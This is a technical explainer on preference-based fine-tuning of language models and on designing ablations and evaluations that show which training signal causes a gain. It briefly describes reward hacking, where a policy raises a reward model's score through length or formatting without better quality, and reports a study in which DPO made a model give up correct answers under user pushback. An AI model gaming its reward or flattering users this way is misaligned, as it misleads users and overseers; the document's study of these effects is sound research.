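# Which training signals drive gains in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

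## How preference-based fine-tuning works and where its signals enter

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its main training on large amounts of text. The model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and becomes more likely to write answers like the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set out an early version in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They asked people to pick the best of four texts, trained a second model to predict those picks, and then trained the language model to write text that the second model scored highly. On writing-style tasks, 5,000 picks were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's text to the original's 86% of the time.

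Language models now often write the answers and pick the better ones, work that people used to do. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, describes a typical sequence. The model first learns to imitate worked answers from stronger models. It then trains on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the better answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model the worse one, and it finishes with reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes imitation followed by training on pairs. Because such a pipeline combines several training signals, the model's final score doesn't show which of them mattered.

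Two answers to the prompt "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" help show where each signal enters. Answer A reads, "**Short answer:** the green fades and the yellow was there all along. Through summer, chlorophyll hides the leaf's yellow pigments. As days shorten, the tree breaks the chlorophyll down and takes back its nutrients, and the yellow shows." Answer B reads, "Cold nights damage the leaves and turn them yellow." Only A is correct. It is also 29 words longer than B and has a phrase in bold.

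### Copying a teacher

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the policy, meaning the language model in training, learns to reproduce given answers. For prompts $x$ and answers $y$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. When a stronger model wrote the answers, that model is the teacher, and the procedure also goes by the name of sequence-level distillation.

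If a teacher wrote answer A, the teacher's text is the first signal to enter, and SFT trains on all of it. The loss gives the words in bold the same weight as the words about chlorophyll. After SFT, developers usually freeze a copy of the policy as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and later stages keep the policy from drifting too far from it.

### Pairs, labels and the Bradley-Terry model

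A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Pipelines differ in where the two answers come from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe in which the policy writes both answers after SFT and people label them. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) took one answer from the teacher and one from the policy, and had a critic (a model that labels training answers) pick the better one. *Olmo 3* uses no critic for many of its pairs. A larger and a smaller model each write an answer, and the larger model's answer is automatically marked chosen.

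A preference pair provides two signals, the label ("A over B") and all the differences between the answers. The label doesn't include a reason. If the preferred answer has a more correct explanation, is longer, and opens in bold, then "prefer correct explanations", "prefer longer answers" and "prefer bold openings" all fit the pair equally well. Determining which rule the policy should learn requires other pairs, such as ones where the more correct answer is shorter.

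To turn labels into something a model can train on, most pipelines use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of A beating B depends on the two scores:

$$p(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and A should win about 82% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change this probability, so preference labels indicate which of two answers is better but not whether either is good.

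### Reward models and the KL penalty

A reward model is a network that learns these scores from the pairs. Developers commonly start it from the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\phi$ the reward model's parameters. On the leaf pair the loss is 0.69 while the two scores are equal and 0.20 once A leads by 1.5. The reward model then usually stays frozen, and its score becomes the signal for reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes new answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A discriminator, trained to tell a teacher's answers from the policy's own, can supply the score instead.

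Whatever the reward model picked up from its pairs, the policy can now pursue in answers that nobody labelled. If the score leans on length, longer answers win. (A reward for length alone can reproduce most of the gain from a learned reward model, as Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found.) Raising the score without raising the quality it should measure is known as reward hacking, and the usual brake on it is a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

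$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference model to write answer A, A loses 0.3 points, and its score drops from 2.0 to 1.7. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep some variety in the answers and to hold the policy within the range of texts where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. In their style tasks, people judged only the style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent.

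### PPO and GRPO

The formula above states a goal and leaves open how to reach it. For years the standard method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO takes several small steps on each batch of answers and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

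Here $y_t$ is the token (roughly, a word) at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that wrote the current batch, and is much more recent than the reference model. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the outcome was than expected, and PPO trains another network, the value function, to estimate what to expect. Clipping removes the incentive for large steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has grown by 20%. On seven robot tasks with identical rewards, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Comparing two pipelines that differ in both optimiser and reward therefore can't isolate the effect of the reward.

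Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, the reward model or an automatic checker scores them as $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer's advantage is its standing within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the group's scores and $s_r$ is their standard deviation.

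The rest resembles PPO, with one change of place for the KL penalty. PPO pipelines commonly subtract it from the reward at each word, while GRPO puts it directly into the objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],$$

with $\rho_i$ now the probability ratio for answer $i$. Some pipelines leave the penalty out. The reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 has none, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

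Suppose the policy writes four answers about the leaves and they score 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even when all four answers are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about coarse rewards. Dividing by the spread can also magnify small differences in score. Suppose four answers are equally correct, but three score 1.00 and one scores 1.04 because it has a phrase in bold. The bold answer's advantage is 1.73, larger than the 1.41 for the best answer in the first group, where quality did vary. A reward model's slight preference for formatting can therefore have a strong effect on the policy when nothing else separates the answers.

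### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from the KL-penalised goal and noted that its best possible policy has a known form,

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

which is the reference model with high-scoring answers weighted up. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean adding up every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = h(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$, where $h(x,y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the best policy's probability for the answer and the reference model's. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

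$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the same quantity for the policy being trained, and it acts as an implicit reward. Training raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

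On the leaf pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.63 if the policy doubles A's probability and halves B's, but also if A's probability halves and B's drops to an eighth of its starting value. The DPO loss depends on how A's probability changes relative to B's, and the policy can lower it by learning any regular difference between chosen and rejected answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that length was a trivial shortcut of this kind in pairs from Qwen and Gemma models. In pairs from OLMo 2 models, the median length difference was close to zero, but formatting habits such as bold text and hash marks still distinguished the two models that wrote the answers.

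*DeepSeekMath* describes all these methods in terms of a source of answers, a source of reward, and an algorithm that turns the reward into a weight on each answer. In SFT the weight is always 1, so changing what the policy learns requires changing the text. The other methods can also make answers less likely.

### Teacher, critic and judge

One strong model can do three jobs around such a pipeline. As teacher it writes training answers, as critic it labels training pairs, and as judge it compares the finished models' answers. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Sharma and colleagues name the jobs separately (they call the judge the "evaluator"), but they deliberately used the same model with the same instructions as critic and judge, so that training and testing would reward the same things. This is a sensible way to give AI feedback its best chance, but when GPT-4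 was also the teacher, it filled all three roles. A higher win rate could then come from better text, from informative labels, or from a policy that has picked up GPT-4's habits, which GPT-4 may favour as judge.

In early work on preference-based fine-tuning, Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it. Their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and the labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. Some labellers apparently checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and the models may have been exploiting that.

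*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models favor students trained on their own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers, and the three teachers judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under that teacher and one other judge. For example, a student that wins 60% with its teacher and 40% with the other judge scores 20%. Between GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student, leakage averaged 23.6%; between GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero. The bias therefore depends on the pair of models, so neither its presence nor its absence can be assumed. Style accounts for a good part of it. In a later run, rewriting the answers to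 remove stylistic habits cut the GPT-Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Overlap between critic and judge did less harm, with leakage of 5.2% when the two big models supplied only labels for DPO. But Li and colleagues tested only one pair of models, and the preference pairs that Sharma and colleagues built contain the teacher's own text, so the lower figure may not apply to those preference pairs.

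### What it means for a signal to drive a gain

"Signal S drives the gain" is a claim about a training run that didn't happen: the same pipeline with S alone replaced. Write $\pi_{S,R}$ for the policy that comes from signal $S$ and everything else $R$, $S'$ for the replacement, and $M$ for the measure of success. The effect of S is

$$\Delta_S = \mathbb{E}\big[M(\pi_{S,R})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M(\pi_{S',R})\big],$$

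averaged over repeated runs, and S drives the gain to the extent that the gain disappears with the swap. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) defines the influence of single training examples in the same way, and insists that the intervention and the retraining process belong to the definition. Change either and the question changes.

| Signal | Where it enters | In the leaf example | A possible replacement |
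|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher text | SFT, and often the chosen answers | The wording of A | Another model's answer to the same prompt |
| Critic label | Labelling of pairs | "A over B" | A coin flip |
| Reward-model or discriminator score | Reinforcement learning | 2.0 for A | Scores shuffled among the answers |
| Gap between the answers | Pairs, then DPO or the reward model | A is right, B is wrong | A closer rival to the same A |
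| Length and formatting | Every stage | 29 extra words, a bold phrase | A cut to B's length, in plain type |

Making one swap alone is hard. A different teacher also writes at a different length, so the first swap in the table tends to bring about the last one too. Replacing an early stage also changes the starting point of every later one. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) deals with this by removing a stage and rerunning the next with the same data, settings and schedule. This is a clean comparison, but it leaves out any effect the early stage would have had on the later data. Effects also need not add up. If teacher text and critic labels both teach the policy to get the leaves right, removing either one may change little, and both will appear to have little effect.

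In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% at the DPO stage, although the DPO data contains no open examples of the behaviour. Training on only the pairs from the large and small Qwen models gave a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs gave 0.6%. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. The increase came mostly from the contrast between the two Qwen models, one of which gives in to pushback far more often than the other. A safety reviewer who read the training answers one by one would not have found the problem.

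Knowing which signals drive gains also helps decide what data to buy. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled pair at about \$1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents, so \$1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or, for helpfulness data, roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic helpfulness data did at least as well at every equal budget tested. But the comparison changes the prompts, answers and labels together, and uses them for both SFT and DPO. It can therefore show which package to buy, but not whether to spend the next dollar on a better writer or a better labeller.

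Developers need to know which signal caused a gain to decide what to improve. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) calls this attribution problem the central unresolved question in its field. Scores from each training stage show which stage produced a gain, but each stage mixes several signals. For example, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest at the DPO stage, while its score on an instruction-following test fell from 77.9 to 75.9 and then rose to 88.2 with reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* also reports a comparison within the DPO stage. Further SFT on the large Qwen model's answers made the policy worse, while similar answers helped when each was paired with a weaker one, so a team that credited the gain to the teacher's answers would have looked for a stronger teacher without recognizing the role of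 the pairing.

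## Designing a comparison that isolates one signal

To isolate one training signal, an experimenter lists every signal in the pipeline, decides whether to remove, replace or randomise each one, and holds the others fixed while changing it. The list should include parts of the pipeline that are easily overlooked as signals, such as prompts and filters for bad pairs. A new critic often comes with new versions of both, and either could produce a gain that people credit to the critic's labels.

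### Remove, replace or randomise

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a pipeline and keeps the rest. Removal is the crudest kind. If a team deletes the DPO stage and the win rate drops from 56% to 50%, the stage contributed six points, but the deletion removed the pairs, the labels and the training updates together, so the team can't tell how much each contributed. Replacement keeps the stage and changes one source. For example, a team can have a different critic label the same pairs or a different teacher answer the same prompts, and can test both changes by pairing every teacher with every critic. It can also have a different model write only the rejected answers.

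Randomising a signal removes only its information and keeps the texts and the number of updates the same. For the two answers about autumn leaves, a coin flip would decide which one to mark as chosen. A random, reversed or uninformative replacement is called a placebo signal. Suppose the DPO stage reaches 52% with coin-flip labels and 55% with a weaker critic's labels. Then two of the six points come from whatever else happens in that stage, and four need informative labels, but only one of those four depends on having the better critic. Someone who only removed the stage would have attributed all six points to the critic.

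### What to hold fixed

Prompts determine which tasks the policy practises, so changing them can look like an improvement in the signal. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained the same two SFT models with DPO on five public preference datasets, holding training settings constant. One dataset contains only programming tasks. Training the Llama model on it raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, the best result of the five. It also lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. A team that introduced a new critic along with those prompts and tested on code could have credited the critic with a large gain unrelated to its labels.

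The starting checkpoint matters as much. ORPO, a relative of DPO, normally trains the base model in a single stage, with the SFT loss and a preference loss added together. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran it this way on Llama 3.1 8B and measured a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with a fixed baseline's. DPO, run after a separate SFT stage, reached 23.4%. Side by side, these numbers look like a clear victory for DPO's loss. But when ORPO also followed an SFT stage, and kept only the preference part of its loss, it reached 24.1%. (The checkpoint alone wasn't enough. ORPO got 13.4% when it started from the SFT model with the SFT term still in its loss.)

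Then there is the training budget. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning on automatically scored maths problems, and found that the pass rate after an amount of compute $C$ is close to

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute needed to reach half the gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Suppose two hypothetical recipes start at 30% with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 55% and reaches half its gain at 2,000 GPU-hours; the second has a ceiling of 61% and reaches half its gain at 5,000. The first recipe leads by 3.6 points at 2,000 GPU-hours but trails by 1.4 at 16,000. If both runs stop early, a signal that only speeds up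 learning looks like one that raises the ceiling.

A pipeline with an extra stage also trains for longer, so its baseline should get the same number of additional updates, on more SFT data or on placebo pairs. Even with equal updates, training time can differ. Li (2026) found in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that, at 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO took about six times as long as SFT, with a gain of 3.6 points on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

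A new method can outscore a baseline just because it was tuned more. Gorbatovski's team added a strength parameter $\beta$ to ORPO and to a simpler relative, ASFT, neither of which had one. Tuning it, with the data and starting model unchanged, added 3.5 points to ORPO's AlpacaEval score and 8.3 to ASFT's. A comparison that tuned $\beta$ for the new method but not for its rival could therefore show a gain of that size from tuning alone. Trying more settings also raises the best score by chance. If nine settings are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the nine will score, on average, about 1.5 points higher than an equally good baseline that is run once.

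Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave each of 17 algorithms the same amount of tuning, three values for each of three settings, which took more than 3,500 training runs. Equal tuning doesn't guarantee that the values suit every method, though. Li compared 20 variants of DPO without tuning each one, and the only variant that did significantly worse than the original was SimPO, by 11.5 points. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, so $\beta$ multiplies much smaller numbers than it does in DPO, yet Li lists the same $\beta$ of 0.1 for both. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method, on a larger model and a different task, SimPO scored 21.5 on the ArenaHard benchmark and DPO scored 19.0.

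Luck can also inflate the result of a single run if the experimenter saves ten checkpoints and reports the one with the best test score. *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of agents that develop machine-learning models, always uses the checkpoint after 100 updates. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains models to describe internal activity in words, picks checkpoints on separate validation data. Either rule is fair if the baseline follows it too.

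### Two signals at once

Even a perfectly matched comparison can produce two different estimates of the same signal's effect. Suppose a pipeline can include teacher text, a reward model, both or neither, and the four versions score as follows.

| | No reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **No teacher text** | 50 | 57 |
| **With teacher text** | 58 | 60 |

Added first, the reward model is worth 7 points. Added after the teacher text, it is worth 2. If the two effects simply added up, the full pipeline would score 65, and the shortfall is the interaction:

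$$60 - 58 - 57 + 50 = -5.$$

A negative interaction means that the signals partly do the same work.

One way to divide the ten-point gain is to average each signal's contribution over the two orders. The reward model gets $(7+2)/2 = 4.5$ and the teacher text $(8+3)/2 = 5.5$. These are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a joint payoff, and they add up to ten. But adding the reward model doesn't produce a 4.5-point gain in either order. A team that already has the teacher text should expect 2 points from it, and a team that can't use the teacher (because of its licence, say) should expect 7.

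Common shortcuts use only part of this table. Adding each signal separately to the baseline gives gains of 8 and 7 points, which sum to 15 although the total gain is only 10. Removing each from the full pipeline gives losses of 3 and 2 points, which leaves 5 points of the gain unexplained. Khatri and colleagues used removal, or leave-one-out, to check each part of a finished recipe. This is the right test of whether a part still contributes, although two overlapping signals can both look unnecessary.

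A full factorial design runs every combination of signals, so the number of versions doubles with each signal added. Five signals need 32 versions, or 96 runs with three repeats of each. The cost of that many runs varies enormously. Li's roughly 240 runs, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, cost about \$705 in total, while a single leave-one-out run in Khatri's study took 16,000 GPU-hours. The full design is worth running when runs are cheap or when the decision depends on which signals to combine. For an expensive pipeline, a sensible compromise is to cut the 32 versions to seven by testing every combination of only the two signals most likely to overlap, such as a teacher's text and a reward model trained on that teacher's labels, and removing the other three one at a time.

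A 2×2 factorial needs all four cells, however. Li found that the ranking of methods reversed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and wanted to know whether the cause was model size or LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. The paper calls its test a 2×2 factorial, but the cell for full training at 7 billion is empty because Li lacked the resources to run it. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion (18.0 against 18.4 for SFT). Its effect at 7 billion, where the reversal happened, is unknown, as Li partly concedes.

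### Ivison and colleagues' staged ablation

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested four components of preference training in stages, which takes far fewer training runs than a full factorial design. The components were the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts the policy answers during reinforcement learning. Every stage started from a strong open SFT model. They first compared 14 preference datasets using DPO, then held the data fixed and compared DPO with PPO. They then kept PPO and varied the reward model, and finally the prompts.

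Data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general tasks. Larger reward models improved maths by up to 5% but helped little elsewhere, and extra prompts helped least.

This ranking comes from one path through the table of combinations. Ivison and colleagues tested the reward models after they had settled on good data and on PPO, so the reward model's figure is more like the 2 in the example above than the 7. They compared datasets using DPO, and the best dataset for DPO may not be the best for training a reward model. Picking the best of 14 datasets also gives more chance of a large gain than picking the better of two algorithms, even if data and algorithm matter equally. Finally, switching from DPO to PPO changed the optimiser and also replaced a fixed set of answers with new ones generated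 by the policy.

Later work supports the finding about data more than the one about PPO. In Djuhera's comparison, the average gain over SFT ranged from 0.1 to 3.9 points on Llama and from 0.5 to 3.0 on Qwen, depending on the dataset. The datasets differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Spangher and colleagues placed DPO in their top group, but not PPO. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, which removed the advantage of fresh answers that PPO had in the 2024 study. This is consistent with the idea that fresh answers, more than PPO itself, produced the earlier gap. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Spangher's team used a 2-billion-parameter model and didn't test maths, where PPO's lead had been largest.

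A ranking of methods on one model may not hold for another. In Li's experiments, SimPO was the worst of five offline methods on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, and the best at 7 billion, with 85.8%, while SFT went from first to last. The task also mattered. The five methods' scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K at the smaller size but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder test. Li still gives a general order of importance in which the loss function is worth about one point. The paper's results at 7 billion parameters don't fit this, because the scores for four preference losses range from 80.2% to 85.8%.

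### Noise from the evaluation

Many of these differences are small enough for chance to produce them. Suppose a judge compares a new model with a baseline on 500 prompts and the new model wins 55%. The 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{500}} = 0.55 \pm 0.044,$$

or 50.6% to 59.4%. The new model is probably better, though perhaps by almost nothing. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons.

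An ablation needs more prompts than a single comparison because it measures the difference between two results. Suppose the full pipeline wins 55% of comparisons against a common baseline and the version without a reward model wins 51%, each on its own set of 500 prompts. The difference is 4 points, with a 95% margin of error of 6.2 points. Testing both versions on the same prompts and comparing their results prompt by prompt usually narrows the margin, as does having the judge compare the two versions directly.

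*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) shows why a model trained with SFT and DPO should be compared directly with one trained with SFT alone. On 150 prompts, the model with both significantly outperformed the untrained baseline, but some or all of that gain could have come from SFT. Its lead over the SFT-only model was inconclusive. The study collected 450 judgments on those prompts, and a confidence interval that treated them as independent would be too narrow, because judgments of the same pair of answers tend to agree.

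Judge errors also make real differences look smaller. Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts and estimated that their judge was right 70% of the time. If its errors favor neither side, a true win rate of 60% shows up as 54%, with a margin of error of 6.9 points. Such a test can detect an algorithm that fails, but it is far too imprecise to rank the good ones.

Short tests with definite answers have the same problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. On small maths tests, the standard deviation ranged from 5 to 15 points. One of these tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer moves the score by more than 3 points.

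### Variation between training runs

Training the same recipe again yields a different model, and adding test questions doesn't reduce this source of noise. The training seed typically sets the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained one recipe with different seeds, on identical data and with no randomness in the evaluation. The project had been reporting differences between recipes that were too small to distinguish from the spread across seeds. Variance from training was roughly twice the sampling variance that the usual error bars reflect.

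Other recent studies report the size of this variation in points. They include *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), on reinforcement learning for programming, and *SD-Search* (2026), on answering questions with a search tool.

| Study | What it repeated | Runs | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLToolBench* | Reinforcement learning, 35B | 3 | 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 32B | 3 | About 0.5 or less |
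| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 7B | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *SD-Search* | Three search methods, 3B | 5 | 0.6 to 1.5 on larger tests, 2.2 to 2.8 on 125 questions |
| Li | SFT and four preference losses, 1.5B | 3 | 0.2 to 1.8 |

These figures are rough. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it. The figures also depend on how much of the pipeline the researchers repeated. Every *MLToolBench* run starts from the same SFT checkpoint, so its one-point figure excludes any variation from rerunning SFT. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reran every stage with each of three seeds and found that DPO varied less than SFT on all three models it tested. But in Li's work with a 3-billion-parameter model, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

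Li's first three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters used different training seeds, but each scored exactly 51.18%. The PyTorch component that shuffles data across processors defaults to seed 0, and Li's code never passed it the training seed, so all three runs were identical. After the fix, the average was 49.08%. Identical scores from different seeds are a reason to check the code before concluding that the method is stable.

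Suppose the standard deviation between runs is one point. The 95% margin on the difference between two pipelines' averages is then about 2.3 points with three runs of each, and about 1.5 with five. In the factorial example, three runs per cell would be enough to distinguish the interaction of −5 points from zero, because its margin is 2.7. A separate comparison with three runs of each pipeline would not be enough for the 2 points that the reward model adds after teacher text, because that gain is smaller than the 2.3-point margin.

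Pairing runs by seed can reduce the compute needed to detect a gain. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* trained with five seeds and calculated the gain from SFT to DPO within each. If three SFT models score 60, 62 and 64, and DPO raises them to 63, 65 and 67, the two sets of scores overlap, but the gain is 3 every time. In that study, the variation in the gains was much smaller than the average gain, although the noise in SFT and DPO scores won't always cancel so well.

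Too few runs can also hide a real effect. In a sweep with five seeds per variant, Li reports that no DPO variant significantly beat the original. ORPO averaged 4.1 points higher, but its p-value of 0.013 missed the 0.0026 threshold that Li set to allow for 19 comparisons. Li estimates that the design could detect a one-point difference, which is hard to reconcile with its failure to confirm a four-point difference. Also, 12 of the 20 variants had identical final training losses across all five seeds, a sign of the same shuffling bug, so it isn't clear how much of the spread came from training. The sweep gives no strong reason to switch from DPO to one of its variants, but it can't rule out that some of them are several points better.

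## Choosing measures that separate quality from style

More runs and more prompts make an ablation more precise, but they can't correct a measure that rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a judge's score is roughly the quality of the answers, $Q$, plus $b$ times a surface feature $F$ such as length. The ablation then estimates

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = \Delta Q + b\,\Delta F.$$

The bias cancels if both versions of the pipeline write answers with the same $F$, but it remains if the signal under test changes $F$, as preference training often does. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that the average answer of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model grew from 204 words to 283 with DPO. Using coin-flip labels as a placebo doesn't remove the bias. Unlike coin-flip labels, real labels on pairs like the leaf answers can teach the policy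 to write more, so a judge that favours length will give higher scores to answers from the policy trained on real labels, even if those labels teach it nothing else.

### Win rates from a judge model

A win rate depends on one judge's verdicts under one set of instructions. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested how repeatable such verdicts are on Arena-Hard, a widely used set of difficult prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the same two models' answers to 500 prompts three times. The score moved by about one point between runs, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Most of these changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. This instability matters little for an ablation that reports only the average, but it makes individual verdicts unreliable for finding out which prompts improved.

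Scores from different judging setups aren't comparable. When Yorke asked for only a verdict, without the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, the score fell by 4.1 points. In an earlier set of runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge lowered it by 4.0. A team that copies its baseline's score from another paper could therefore appear to gain or lose about four points because of the judging setup alone. The risk is larger when a judge marks single answers as right or wrong. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 10 models as judges and found that switching between them rarely changed accuracy much but changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points.

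A judge can give repeatable scores and still reward the wrong things. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues altered their highest-scoring model's answers in several ways. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is imperfect because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error was in one place. But a judge that deducts so little for an important factual error is poorly suited to testing whether a signal makes a policy more accurate.

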